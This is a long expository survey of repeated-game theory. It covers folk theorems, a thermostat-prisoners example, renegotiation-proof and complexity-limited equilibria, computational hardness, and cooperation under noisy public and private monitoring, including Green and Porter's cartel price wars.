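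Suppose N prisoners follow this plan with x in place of 99. A prisoner who turns down to 30 cools the room by at most 70/N degrees, and the next round is then at 100 degrees when it would have been at x. So nobody departs if

δ(100 − x) ≥ 70/N, which means x ≤ 100 − 70/(Nδ).

As δ approaches 1, this limit rises toward 100 − 70/N. That is the minmax level, so no equilibrium can be hotter on average.

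| Players | Limit for very patient players | Hottest room under this plan at δ = 0.9 | Patience needed for a 60-degree room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 61.1 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 93 | 92.2 | 0.175 |
| 100 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 0.0175 |
| 1,000 | 99.93 | 99.92 | 0.00175 |

When everyone sees every dial, adding players makes the worst equilibrium hotter and reduces the patience needed to sustain a bad one. A hundred prisoners can hold a room at 60 degrees even if they give the next round only a fiftieth of the weight of the present one. One prisoner's power to cool the room shrinks as 70/N, while the others' combined power to heat it hardly changes. The result depends on everyone noticing a change in one dial out of a hundred, and a later section covers what happens when they can't.

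The prisoners share one payoff, so the lower bound that applies to them is the effective minmax payoff of Wen (1994), in *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information*. How it can differ from the ordinary minmax payoff is easiest to see in a small example from Yoon (2003), in *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games*. Two players always receive the same payoff:

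| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 3 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0 |

The column player can hold the row player to 1 by choosing R, so the row player's ordinary minmax payoff is 1. But the column player shares the row player's payoff and would rather choose L. The effective minmax therefore lets whichever of the two can improve matters most do so:

min over action combinations of (max over players j who share i's interests of (max over j's own actions of u_i)).

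The worst starting point is D and R, which gives 0. From there the row player can get 1 by deviating and the column player can get 2, so the effective minmax payoff is 2. In the thermostat game the ordinary and effective minmax payoffs are equal, so the shared payoff gives the prisoners no extra protection.

### What a forecaster loses

Because the repeated game has a range of equilibrium temperatures instead of just 30 degrees, it is also hard to predict the effect of a change in the game. Suppose an engineer refits the dials so that they go down to 20. In the one-shot game, the room cools from 30 to 20. In the repeated game, the range of equilibrium temperatures goes from 30–99.3 to 20–99.2, so a rise from 40 to 80 after the refit fits the theory as well as a fall to 20 would. Theorists can still predict how the ends of the range move, and these can respond to changes that would not matter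 in a single round. Capping the dials at 60 leaves the one-shot equilibrium at 30, since nobody playing a single round would set a dial that high, but it lowers the hottest repeated-game equilibrium from 99.3 to 59.7.

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, describe an optimist's and a pessimist's reading of the folk theorems. For the optimist, often someone who designs rules for others, the theorems show that repetition can make cooperation possible where a single round would rule it out. The pessimist, whom they describe as a computer scientist, focuses on the worst equilibrium, which can be worse in the repeated game than in a single round. Either way, they write, Nash equilibria of repeated games "lose much of their predictive power".

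The thermostat dialogue takes the pessimist's side. One of its speakers argues that patient players in a prisoner's dilemma can already sustain cooperation by threatening to defect, so giving them a harsher way to hurt each other lowers the minmax payoffs and adds only bad equilibria. This holds for patient players, but impatient ones may need the harsher threat. In the ten-player contribution game, universal contribution requires a δ of at least 0.44 when the worst punishment is a payoff of 0. If the group could hold a deviator to a payoff of −1, a δ of 0.4/1.9, or about 0.21, would be enough for a Nash equilibrium.

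### The dispute over the 99-degree room

Many readers of the thermostat posts rejected the example. Some had missed that a Nash equilibrium takes the other players' plans as given. Others accepted the mathematics but disputed its relevance, and their objections are better.

One objection is that nobody would arrive at such a plan, because it requires people to punish someone for doing them a favour. If the prisoners punished only those who set their dials above 99, the plan would collapse, because each of them could gain by turning down. Defenders replied that calling the plan an equilibrium means only that it would persist once in place. One reader suggested that the room may once have been freezing, so a rule to set the dials to 99 made sense, and people kept punishing those who broke it after the cold had passed. That is a guess, but customs that harm everyone who keeps them are not hard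 to find, and fear of the neighbours' reaction is a plausible reason why they last.

A second objection is that two prisoners can gain by deviating together. If they set 30 and stay there, the worst the other 98 can do is set 100, which puts the room at 98.6 degrees. Everyone is better off than at 99, so the 99-degree room is not a strong equilibrium in Aumann's sense. Cooler rooms take larger groups to improve on in this way. It takes three prisoners at 98 degrees, 29 at 80 and 51 at 65.

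The forum post *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* begins with one prisoner who always sets 30. Under the original rule, a single departure triggers the full punishment, and further departures don't add to it. Because he departs every round, every round is a punishment round, and the others can turn down to 30 without making the punishment worse. They all do, which eliminates the bad equilibrium.

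The post then repairs the plan by making the punishment depend on how many prisoners deviate. Everyone starts at 99 − m, and the prescribed setting rises by one degree for each prisoner who deviated in the last round, up to 100. With m = 20, the room starts at 79 degrees. If twenty prisoners always set 30, the other eighty set 99 and the room is at 85.2. A twenty-first who joins them lowers the current temperature by at most 0.7 degrees and makes the next round 0.8 degrees hotter, which deters anyone with a δ of at least 0.875. The repair stops working at around thirty deviators, because too few people are left to raise the heat. A bad equilibrium can therefore withstand a lot of irrational behaviour if its starting temperature is not too high.

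Another reader simulated the question on a computer. Each prisoner could always set 30, always set 100, follow the 99-degree plan or choose at random. At each step, a prisoner kept the current strategy with probability 7/8 and otherwise picked a new one, with higher-payoff strategies more likely. In all ten runs, everyone ended up at 30 within 10,000 steps. Because the runs started from random strategies, they are evidence that learners would not find the 99-degree room, but weaker evidence that a group already in it would leave. Even in such a group, about twelve prisoners in a hundred would reconsider at every step, while Nash equilibrium only guarantees that no prisoner gains by deviating alone.

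Another reader thought the example was misleading because the prisoners' interests coincide, and people with identical interests generally manage to cooperate. This seems right as a forecast for the thermostat game, but it doesn't follow from equilibrium theory. The forecast needs another basis, such as communication, learning or, in laboratory experiments, the measures of strategic risk that a later section describes. Since the 1980s theorists have tried to build some of these considerations into the definition of equilibrium.

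### Letting the players talk again

A threat can be credible in Selten's sense even if everyone would prefer to drop it. After one prisoner turns down a dial, all hundred are supposed to sit through a round at 100 degrees, but they could agree to go back to 99 immediately. If they expect to do so, nobody fears the punishment. Joseph Farrell raised this problem in 1983 and proposed that equilibria should be *renegotiation-proof*. In 1989, Farrell and Maskin published a definition of the term, and so did Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray.

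In the weak version, a subgame-perfect equilibrium passes if no history leads to a future that every player prefers to the future after some other history. In the thermostat game, everyone has the same payoff, so if two histories led to different average temperatures, everyone would prefer the cooler one. The future must therefore be worth the same after every history, including one in which somebody has just turned down a dial. Nothing then deters anyone from setting 30, so the only equilibrium that passes is 30 degrees forever.

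The effect on the partnership from the first section is much milder. Each partner gets 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk. If only one works, the worker gets −1 and the shirker gets 3. The familiar threat to shirk forever fails the test, since both partners would rather return to work. According to the review of Eric van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), the usual proof of the perfect folk theorem has this defect in general. But the partners can punish a shirker by having that partner work alone for one round while the other shirks, after which both go back to work.

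The culprit gains 1 by shirking but loses 3 in the next round, getting −1 instead of 2. Refusing to do the penance also gains 1 (0 instead of −1), but the culprit then faces another round of penance and again loses 3. So the plan works for any δ of at least 1/3, the same threshold as for the threat to shirk forever. The innocent partner gets 3 during the penance and so has no wish to cancel it.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, reported a general theorem on sustaining cooperation when punishments are not allowed to harm both players. Van Damme's observations on the prisoner's dilemma are a special case of it. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that almost every two-player game with finitely many actions has an efficient weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Günther,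 Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a counterexample to one step in Farrell and Maskin's original proof of their sufficient conditions and repaired the proof by making the conditions slightly stricter.

The weak test allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. Two partners who always shirk pass it because their future is the same after every history. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* points out that any one-shot equilibrium repeated forever passes for this reason, even if the players have a better equilibrium available. Stronger versions of the test also compare a plan with other equilibria. The paper also models the renegotiation, giving one player a possible chance to propose a new plan after each round.

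Renegotiation-proofness gives a single prediction in the thermostat game but leaves at least two, 0 and 2, in the partnership. It also assumes that players can easily agree to cancel a punishment, and prisoners who could do that would presumably have agreed on 30 degrees in the first place.

### Taking turns

Changing the timing of moves can achieve the same without any conversation. Yoon discusses a 1997 result by Roger Lagunoff and Akihiko Matsui for games in which all players receive the same payoff. If only one player can move in each round and the players are patient, only the best outcome can occur in subgame-perfect equilibrium.

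The prisoners show why. Suppose they choose their first settings together, and after that only one of them may change a dial in each round, in a fixed rotation. If every dial is at 30, whoever's turn it is can leave the dial alone, which gives 30 degrees now and leaves the next prisoner in the same position. Nothing worse than 30 degrees forever can therefore follow from this position. If every dial but one is at 30 and the owner of the last dial is about to move, turning it down secures 30 degrees forever, so this prisoner will not accept anything much worse. The same reasoning extends, one dial at a time, to a room in which every dial is at 100.

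In the worst case the temperature falls by 0.7 degrees a round and reaches 30 after a hundred rounds. At δ = 0.999, no subgame-perfect equilibrium can have a discounted average above about 33.4 degrees. If all prisoners move at once, the others can override one prisoner's lower setting in the next round, but if they move in turn, that dial stays down while each of the others decides whether to follow.

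The conclusion depends on the shared payoff. Yoon had shown that the full folk theorem holds for games with staggered moves if no two players have equivalent utilities and everyone gets to move often enough.

### Charging for complicated plans

One reader of the posts noticed another weakness in the prisoners' plan. Someone who always sets 99 but would never join a punishment does as well as the others as long as nobody departs from the plan. Keeping a punishment ready brings no visible benefit, so people might stop doing so if it were even slightly burdensome.

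In 1986 Ariel Rubinstein modeled a strategy as a simple machine with a finite number of states. Each state specifies an action, and the opponent's action determines the next state. "Work until the other shirks, then shirk forever" needs two states, and "always work" needs one. Rubinstein's players maximize their long-run average payoff and, among strategies with equal payoffs, prefer the one with fewer states.

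When players prefer machines with fewer states, two players who each threaten to shirk forever if the other shirks are no longer in equilibrium. Neither machine ever enters its punishment state, so each player can drop that state and always work. Once one player does so, the other does best to shirk.

Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, asked how large the fixed cost λ of each state in a player's machine has to be before each kind of outcome disappears. They proved that any positive cost removes some payoffs. A player can always switch to the one-state machine that always defects, so nobody will use a very large machine. With the partnership's payoffs and λ = 0.1, no equilibrium machine has more than 31 states. There are only finitely many machines that small, so only finitely many of the infinitely many payoffs that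 the folk theorem allows can still occur in equilibrium.

Cooperation can still survive through what they call a password. In the partnership, each machine shirks in the first round. If the other shirks too, it moves to a second state, where it works as long as the other does. If the other departs from this pattern, it returns to the first state. Two such machines shirk once and then work forever, for 2 − 2λ each. A player who saves a state by always working meets an opponent that keeps shirking, and receives −1 in every round. One who always shirks gets 0 and 3 in turn, which averages 1.5 − λ after the cost of the single state. The password does at least as well as either alternative as long as λ is at most 0.5, which is also the highest cost at which any Nash equilibrium yields lasting cooperation with these payoffs. The punishment state is now worth its cost because both machines pass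 through it at the start.

The same trick can make the 99-degree room an equilibrium again. Every prisoner's machine starts at 100, moves to 99 once all the dials have been at 100, and returns to 100 after any departure. A prisoner who always sets 30 then keeps the others at 100, so the room stays at 99.3 degrees. Following the rule brings it down to 99, which is worth an extra state if the penalty for that state is no more than 0.3 degrees a round.

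Rubinstein's stricter concept, *semi-perfect* equilibrium, eliminates the password because it requires each machine to remain the best choice at every later point in play, as well as at the start. Once the partners are working, each could discard the password state, so lasting cooperation is impossible at any positive cost. Besides constant shirking, a cycle in which the partners take turns exploiting each other can survive. Each gets 1 on average, and each machine keeps using both of its states. Muhammad and Joseph showed that, with the partnership's payoffs, this cycle survives up to λ = 0.5, and that only shirking is left above λ = 1. They conjecture that 0.5 is the true threshold, and a computer search over small machines was consistent with this.

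Muhammad and Joseph's survey of the earlier work shows that other ways of measuring complexity give other answers. Banks and Sundaram (1990) counted the rules that connect the states as well as the states themselves, and only one-shot equilibrium play in every round remained. Binmore and Samuelson (1992) combined Rubinstein's preferences with a test of evolutionary stability, and only outcomes with the highest total payoff passed. Cooper (1996) subtracted a small amount from the payoff for each state, used a weaker stability test, and recovered nearly every payoff between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Neyman (1985) showed that a limit on complexity can even add equilibria, by supporting cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. These results range from the one-shot outcome to almost the whole folk theorem, so predictions based on complexity are only as reliable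 as the evidence for the measure used, and these papers offer little of that evidence.

### One round of memory

Restricting what players can remember doesn't narrow the outcomes much either. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) covers players who respond only to the opponent's last action. In an *additive* game, a payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own action and another that depends on the opponent's. The two-player thermostat game is additive.

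They found every symmetric equilibrium among such strategies. Each belongs to a class defined by the set of actions that the players use against each other. Any non-empty set of actions can define a class, so a game with three actions has up to seven classes, though some may be empty. Against a strategy in a given class, an opponent who uses only that class's actions gets the same payoff however they mix them, and one who uses any other action gets no more.

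Two prisoners can sustain the worst case in the table by remembering only one round. Each sets 65 if the other set 65 in the previous round, and 100 otherwise. A prisoner who always sets 30 gains nothing, because the other responds with 100 and the average is still 65.

To see which classes of strategy would arise, Lesigang and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who imitated successful strategies, with new strategies tried 100 million times. Players could make a full gift, worth between 2.2 and 4 to the recipient at a cost of 1, make a moderate gift, worth 2 at a cost of 0.5, or give nothing. Most of the population settled on the moderate gift when the full gift's benefit was lower in its range, and on the full gift when it was higher. The other classes were rare. Strategies that use all three actions and give every opponent the same payoff make up about as much of the space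 of possible strategies as those that settle on one action, but new strategies displaced them more often than any other class.

This prediction is sharper than equilibrium alone gives. But it comes from a learning process that draws new strategies evenly from all the reactive ones, and people who experiment differently might well reach a different outcome.

### Finding an equilibrium at all

Having many equilibria does not always make one easy to find. Littman and Stone gave a fast algorithm for two-player repeated games in 2005. For three or more players, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2007) that the problem is as hard as finding an equilibrium of a one-shot game. The one-shot problem belongs to a class called PPAD, in which a solution always exists but probably no algorithm can find one quickly in every case.

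The proof adds an extra player, the "kibitzer", to an ordinary game. In each round the kibitzer picks one of the other players and names an action that player could have taken instead. The player then pays the kibitzer whatever that action would have gained, or receives whatever it would have lost. All other payoffs are 0. If two partners both work, for example, the kibitzer can pick one of them and name "shirk". That partner would have earned 3 instead of 2 by shirking in the original game, so the kibitzer collects 1.

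Every player can avoid losses by choosing a best reply to the others in the original game, and the kibitzer can avoid them by copying one player's choices. Since the payoffs always add up to 0, everyone gets exactly 0 in any equilibrium of the repeated game. But the kibitzer could get more than 0 in any round where the players were not in a one-shot equilibrium. The players must therefore be in a one-shot equilibrium in every round that can occur, so solving the repeated game also solves the one-shot game.

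Borgs and colleagues also showed that with three players it is hard even to compute the minmax payoffs on which the folk theorem's threats depend. These results concern the hardest games. An equilibrium of the contribution game can be found by hand, and there are fast approximate methods for large games with few actions in which only the number of people taking each action matters.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accepted the proof but disputed its assumptions. They argued that if speed of computation matters, it should also limit the players, including any who look for a profitable deviation. With players limited in this way and able to remember their earlier calculations, they found an algorithm that quickly computes an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of players.

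With three players, two must punish the third by choosing at random, and the best separate lotteries are hard to compute. A standard method would find the best punishment quickly if the two could coordinate their random choices in secret, but every move is public. Halpern and colleagues therefore have the punishers use public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets over a public channel. After a deviation, the punishers send encrypted messages through their moves in the game, agree on a secret random number, and use it to generate choices that look random to the deviator. The deviator could break the code only with more computing power than the model allows.

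They also made the threat credible by limiting the length of the punishment, as Fudenberg and Maskin had done, and by having the players change keys regularly, so that someone who knew one key could not gain much from it. The algorithm returns one of many equilibria. A group that wants to use it must still agree on which payoffs to aim for, and an outsider who runs it learns nothing about which equilibrium the group has chosen.

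## Noisy observation among a fixed number of players, 1984 to 2026

The proofs so far assume that everyone can see who broke the plan, but often they can't. In one of the introductory examples in *Repeated Games II* (Levin 2006), a careful firm still sometimes makes a bad product. Its customers can't tell bad luck from neglect, and if they forgive every bad product, the firm has no reason to be careful. Some punishments therefore have to fall on players who did nothing wrong. When everyone sees everything, a threat that works never has to be carried out, but under noise the group has to carry out its threats repeatedly, which lowers its payoffs.

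The partnership from the first section shows how much noisy observation can reduce payoffs. Suppose the partners see only whether each round's result is good or bad, not each other's effort. The result is good with probability 0.9 if both work and 0.5 if only one does. The partners work until the first bad result and then shirk forever. Even if both always work, the first bad result arrives after ten rounds on average. Each partner averages about 1.05 instead of 2 at δ = 0.9, and only 0.18 at δ = 0.99. More patient partners do worse because they put most of the weight on later rounds, when they have almost certainly stopped working.

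### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that prices under a stable cartel can collapse, stay low for some time and then recover. Economists used to take this pattern as a sign that a cartel had broken down or that the established firms were fighting off a newcomer.

In their model, the first section's example of public monitoring, firms see only a market price that also moves with demand. The firms agree on quotas, a trigger price and a length of time T. They keep to their quotas until the price falls below the trigger, then produce their one-shot equilibrium outputs for T − 1 rounds, regardless of the price, before returning to the quotas.

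Let m be a firm's expected profit per round under the quotas, c its profit in a price war, and F the chance that the price falls below the trigger when everyone keeps to the quotas. The firm's average payoff is then

c + (m − c) × (1−δ) / (1 − δ + (δ − δ^T)F).

In Green and Porter's numerical example, a round is a week, F is 0.025 and T is 11. The cartel colludes for forty weeks on average, fights a price war for ten, and then colludes again. A very patient firm keeps 1/(1 + 10 × 0.025), or 80 per cent, of the gain from collusion. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the American railroads' freight cartel of the 1880s, which Green and Porter thought their model fitted well.

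A firm that produces slightly more than its quota earns slightly more now but makes a war more likely. The quotas are an equilibrium only if, at the margin, the two effects cancel:

extra profit from one more unit = rise in the chance of a war × cost of a war.

In the example, a ten-week war costs a patient firm about eight weeks' worth of m − c, because the firm would have spent a fifth of its time at war anyway. If one more unit raises the chance of a war by one percentage point, the unit costs the firm 8 per cent of a week's gain from collusion, so the cartel needs quotas at which the unit brings in exactly that much. The best such quotas usually differ from a monopolist's, because the firms give up some profit in good times to have fewer or shorter wars.

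Every firm can work out that the others are keeping to their quotas. So when the price collapses, they all know that weak demand caused it, but they start a price war anyway. During the war each firm is playing a best reply to the others, so none gains by cutting its own output. And if the firms ignored a low price because they knew nobody had cheated, the quotas would no longer be best replies in normal times.

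The model assumes that all firms see the same price and can vary only their output, so they cannot single out a suspect for punishment. Green and Porter themselves called its direct applicability "severely limited".

### Paying for today's effort with promises

Green and Porter studied one kind of punishment. Finding the best that a cartel or a partnership can do would require comparing all possible plans, each an endless list of instructions. In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) searched through payoffs instead. In a perfect public equilibrium, the play after any public signal is also a perfect public equilibrium, so the future matters only through the payoff each player expects from it. Each round then works like a one-shot game in which a player gets today's payoff with weight 1−δ and an expected future payoff,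 which depends on the signal, with weight δ.

They call a set of payoffs *self-generating* if the players can achieve every payoff in it through actions today and promised future payoffs from the same set, with nobody gaining by choosing a different action. Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff, since the players can deliver each promised payoff in the same way in every later period. Without the bound, they could keep promising larger payoffs and never deliver them. The set of all perfect public equilibrium payoffs is the largest bounded self-generating set.

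For the partnership, let v be the best payoff that the partners can reach if they always treat each other alike. After a good result they promise each other v again, and after a bad one some lower w. Shirking gains 1 today and raises the chance of a bad result by 0.4, so both work only if

0.4 δ (v − w) ≥ 1 − δ.

The smallest gap that will do is v − w = (1−δ)/(0.4δ), which is 0.28 at δ = 0.9. Bad results come up a tenth of the time even when both work, so

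v = (1−δ) × 2 + δ(v − 0.1(v − w)).

Substituting the smallest gap for v − w gives v = 2 − 0.1/0.4 = 1.75. Wolitzky derives the general formula, v = 2 − (1−p)/(p−q), where p is the chance of a good result when both work and q is the chance when one shirks. The partners can deliver w by tossing a public coin after each bad result, then shirking forever with a probability of 16 per cent and otherwise carrying on.

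The method also works when nobody can guess the answer. It starts with all feasible payoffs, keeps those that promises of future payoffs from that set can support, and repeats the step with the payoffs that remain. In the partnership at δ = 0.9, the highest equal payoff falls from 2 to 1.975 after one pass and 1.953 after two, and approaches 1.75 with further passes.

Under certain conditions, every promise in the best equilibria is an extreme point of the set. In the optimal cartel that the same three economists described in 1986, firms respond to each price by either restarting the best equilibrium or beginning the worst, so they produce only two quantities. The blog post *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010) quotes David Pearce's explanation that a milder punishment covering a wider range of prices separates good behaviour from bad less accurately. It is better to punish severely, and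 only after the prices that most strongly suggest cheating.

### Why punishing everyone wastes payoff

The discount factor does not appear in the formula for v. The table compares the plan that ends the partnership at the first bad result with the best plan that treats both partners alike.

| δ | Payoff if the first bad result ends the partnership | Chance that a bad result ends it under the best plan | Payoff under the best plan |
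|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.16 | 1.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.014 | 1.75 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.0014 | 1.75 |

As the partners become more patient, they can end the partnership less often, but they lose more when it ends, and the two effects cancel exactly. The waste of 0.25 depends only on how informative the result is. It disappears if bad results never happen while both partners work.

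Treating the partners differently does not help here. Suppose that after a bad result the partners cut partner 1's future payoff and give the difference to partner 2. The total payoff is unchanged and partner 1 has more reason to work, but partner 2 now gains from bad results and has more reason to shirk. A bad result is equally strong evidence of shirking by either partner, so to discourage both from shirking, the partners have to lower both future payoffs after it. Roy Radner, Roger Myerson and Eric Maskin published an example of this kind in 1986, in which a partnership falls short of full efficiency however patient the partners are.

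### Telling the players apart

Now suppose that each partner's work produces its own result, good with probability 0.9 if that partner works and 0.5 otherwise. Wolitzky lets the partners pay each other. Whoever has a bad result pays the other 1/(0.9 − 0.5) = 2.5, and if anyone refuses to pay, both shirk forever. A partner who shirks gains 1 but expects to pay 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 more, so working is a best reply. The payments cancel on average, so each partner gets the full 2. Paying is worthwhile if δ is at least about 0.56.

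The ten-player contribution game works in the same way. Suppose the published list of contributors gets each name wrong a tenth of the time. A player who holds back gains 0.4 but raises the chance that their name is missing from 0.1 to 0.9. A fine of 0.5 for each missing name, shared among the other nine players, is therefore enough to deter holding back, and everyone still averages 0.5. If the group instead stopped contributing whenever any name was missing, it would raise a false alarm in 65 per cent of rounds. By the same reasoning as in the partnership, the punishments would have to waste 0.84 per round, more than the 0.5 each player has to lose, so the plan would fail however patient the players were.

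Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maskin turned this idea into a general theorem in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994). It has two conditions on the signals:

- Each player's actions must leave different statistical traces. If a player could imitate the traces of one action by mixing others, no promise tied to the signal might be able to make that player choose it.
- For any two players there must be some combination of actions from which a deviation by one never produces the same distribution of signals as a deviation by the other.

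If these conditions and Fudenberg and Maskin's full-dimensionality condition hold, sufficiently patient players can achieve any payoffs inside the feasible set and above the minmax levels in a perfect public equilibrium.

A partner who owes something can repay it without money by working for a while as the other shirks, though they then produce a total of 2 instead of the 4 they produce when both work. The proof keeps that loss small by aiming for a set of payoffs with a smooth edge, slightly inside the feasible limit. The promised payoffs only have to move by an amount proportional to 1−δ. Moving that far along a tangent to a smooth curve leaves a point at a distance from the curve proportional to (1−δ)², which becomes negligible even compared with the weight of a single round as δ approaches 1.

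The second condition is weaker than it looks. When both partners are supposed to work, a bad joint result may not reveal who shirked. But suppose the result can be good, middling or bad, and the plan has partner 2 shirk now and then. If partner 1 also shirks, then in some rounds nobody works, which cannot happen when only partner 2 shirks. The mix of results therefore indicates who shirked. The players need only a little of this planned shirking, which *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005), a blog post that draws on a survey by Pearce, identifies as the surprising part of the proof.

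Another post on the same blog, *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010), notes that almost all games satisfy the second condition if there are at least as many possible signals as the combined number of actions of any two players. The two partners have four actions in total, but in the wasteful version of the partnership they see only two signals. Songzi Du later found a mistake in the proof of one of the theorem's lemmas, and the *Erratum* gives a correct proof of the lemma as originally stated.

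The theorem does not cover the thermostat game, where all players receive the same payoff, but the game still has very hot equilibria when observation is noisy. Suppose ten prisoners see only a display that reads "hot" with probability 0.9 if all dials are at 100 and with probability 0.5 if one of them is at 30, with proportionate probabilities for settings in between. They all set 100. After each "hot" reading, a public coin releases them to 30 degrees forever with a small probability, about one in 300 at δ = 0.99. A prisoner who switches to 30 cools the room by 7 degrees now but makes release less likely, and the two effects cancel. The discounted average temperature is 84.25 degrees, compared with a limit of 93 when everyone sees every dial.

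### When each player sees something different

With private signals, the players no longer share a record from which they can tell whether they are cooperating or punishing. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, illustrates the difficulty with a two-round game. Two partners first choose whether to work. In the second round each picks G or B, and they get 3 each if both pick G, 1 each if both pick B and 0 each if their choices differ. If they see each other's effort, they can both work and then both pick G, switching to B if either shirked.

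Suppose instead that each partner gets an independent private signal of whether both worked, and that each signal is right 99.9 per cent of the time. In an equilibrium where both are certain to work, a partner who gets a bad signal concludes that it is wrong, since the other must have worked. The signal also gives no information about what the other has seen. The partner therefore ignores it and picks G, as long as G is the only best reply. Nobody then punishes shirking, so both partners shirk, although the same plan works when signals are perfect.

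Hitoshi Matsushima proved a general version in 1991. He assumed that the stage game has a single equilibrium, which involves no randomization, and that the signals are independent and every signal is possible whatever the players do. If players don't randomize and ignore information that tells them nothing about the others, noise eliminates every equilibrium except playing the one-shot equilibrium in every round, even with two players and at any δ.

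Later work dropped one or another of the restrictions. If the signals are almost always the same for everyone, many public equilibria remain equilibria. If players can announce what they saw, they can create a public record. Players can also randomize. If one partner sometimes shirks, the other has a reason to take a bad signal seriously. These randomized plans are delicate because each player's randomizing has to justify the other's.

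In another approach, each partner is in either a good state, in which they work, or a bad state, in which they shirk. A partner in the good state who sees the other shirk moves to the bad state with some small probability, and a partner in the bad state who sees the other work moves back with some small probability. With perfect observation and δ = 0.9, both probabilities are 1/18. The other partner then does equally well by working or shirking, whatever state the first is in, so their beliefs about that state don't matter. If each private signal is wrong a tenth of the time, slightly larger probabilities make working and shirking equally good again, and the partners can get up to 2 − 0.1/0.8 = 1.875. Greater patience does not raise that figure.

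*Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, by Jeffrey Ely, Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski, uses a variant of the self-generation method to find all the payoffs that belief-free equilibria can reach. Wolitzky questions how realistic these equilibria are, because indifferent players must base their choices on a record that is of no use to them, when any slight mood or preference could decide the choice instead.

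Players can do better by reviewing evidence pooled over many rounds. Over a hundred rounds, a partner who always works leaves about ten bad signals, give or take three, and one who always shirks leaves about ninety, so a punishment based on the total will hardly ever fall on an innocent partner. However, a partner whose record is already good can shirk towards the end of the review. In 2022 Takuo Sugaya proved a folk theorem for very general private signals, using long reviews of this kind in which the players also use their actions as messages to coordinate punishments. The theorem shows that suitable strategies exist, but it is much less useful as a guide to what real players would do.

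### Testing for cheats

Capitaine and colleagues wanted strategies that people could carry out. Their players test whether one another's actions fit agreed probabilities, so the only noise comes from the players' own randomizing.

In one version, the players keep a running score for each person, starting at 1. After each action, they multiply the score by the probability of that action estimated from the person's past record, divided by the agreed probability. To limit the chance of wrongful punishment to 5 per cent over the whole infinite game, two players punish when a score reaches 40. Someone who should toss a fair coin but always shows heads has a score of 28 after eight rounds and 51 after nine, so punishment starts after the ninth. The guarantee against deviators covers only those who use the same wrong odds in every round, and the strategies are an approximate Nash equilibrium but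 not a subgame-perfect one.

In the other version, the players divide the game into blocks and compare each block's frequencies with the agreed odds. This deters all kinds of deviation, and the equilibrium is approximately subgame-perfect after all but a few unlikely histories. But if the players keep testing forever, some block will eventually fail by chance. Even players who never deviate are then punished permanently, although late enough on average to make little difference to payoffs.

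The blocks are also very long. For two players with two actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1, and an error of 0.1, the formula gives blocks of about 1.1 million rounds and requires a δ within about six billionths of 1. Capitaine and colleagues' theorems cover only payoffs at least as good as those of the one-shot equilibrium they use as punishment, although they describe the result as covering every payoff above the minmax level.

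### Which limit comes first

For a given group with given signals, then, noise alone does not bring back the one-shot prediction. It trims the set of equilibria when the signals cannot tell players apart, and when they can, enough patience restores almost all of it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Informational Requirements for Cooperation*, proved a bound that shows how patience makes up for poor signals. For any Nash equilibrium and any deviation, with all quantities averaged over the whole game,

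gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1−δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff ).

Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the signal probabilities. In one of their examples, two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. A separate signal reports each player's action. If the signals are right only 51 per cent of the time, the bound allows a player to cooperate at most 3 per cent of the time at δ = 0.9 and 36 per cent at δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.999, it rules out nothing.

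The signals have to stay the same as δ rises. That is reasonable if δ rises because the players care more about the future, but not if it rises because they meet more often. A manager who checks sales every day instead of every month discounts less between checks, but also learns less from each one. In a version of the example with shorter and shorter rounds, the two effects cancel and the limit on cooperation does not change.

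Adding players can have the same effect as shortening the rounds. One dial has less effect on the average temperature in a larger group, so the prisoners learn less about any one of them from a thermometer with a fixed error. The right-hand side of the bound grows without limit as δ approaches 1 with the group size fixed, but it shrinks towards zero if δ is fixed while the group grows and each deviation becomes harder to detect.

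## Many players under noise, 1980 to 2016

In the contribution game with a published list of names, everyone can contribute in equilibrium if δ is at least 0.5, whether the group has ten members or a million. The same is true if players learn only the exact fraction who contributed, because a single missing contribution lowers that fraction by 1/N and everyone can respond by no longer contributing.

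Economists often model a large group as a *continuum*, with one player for every point on a line, so that each player is an infinitely small part of the whole. The fraction who contribute then does not change when one player holds back, so the others have nothing to respond to. Each player therefore gains 0.5 by holding back, and nobody contributes at any δ below 1.

Economists use games with a continuum of players to approximate games with many players, and expect the two to have similar equilibria. Green's *Continuum and Finite-Player Noncooperative Models of Competition* works out when the limit of finite-game equilibria is an equilibrium of the continuum game. In repeated games with exact observation, the equilibria can be very different, with full contribution in a large finite group and none in the continuum.

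### Players whom nobody can notice

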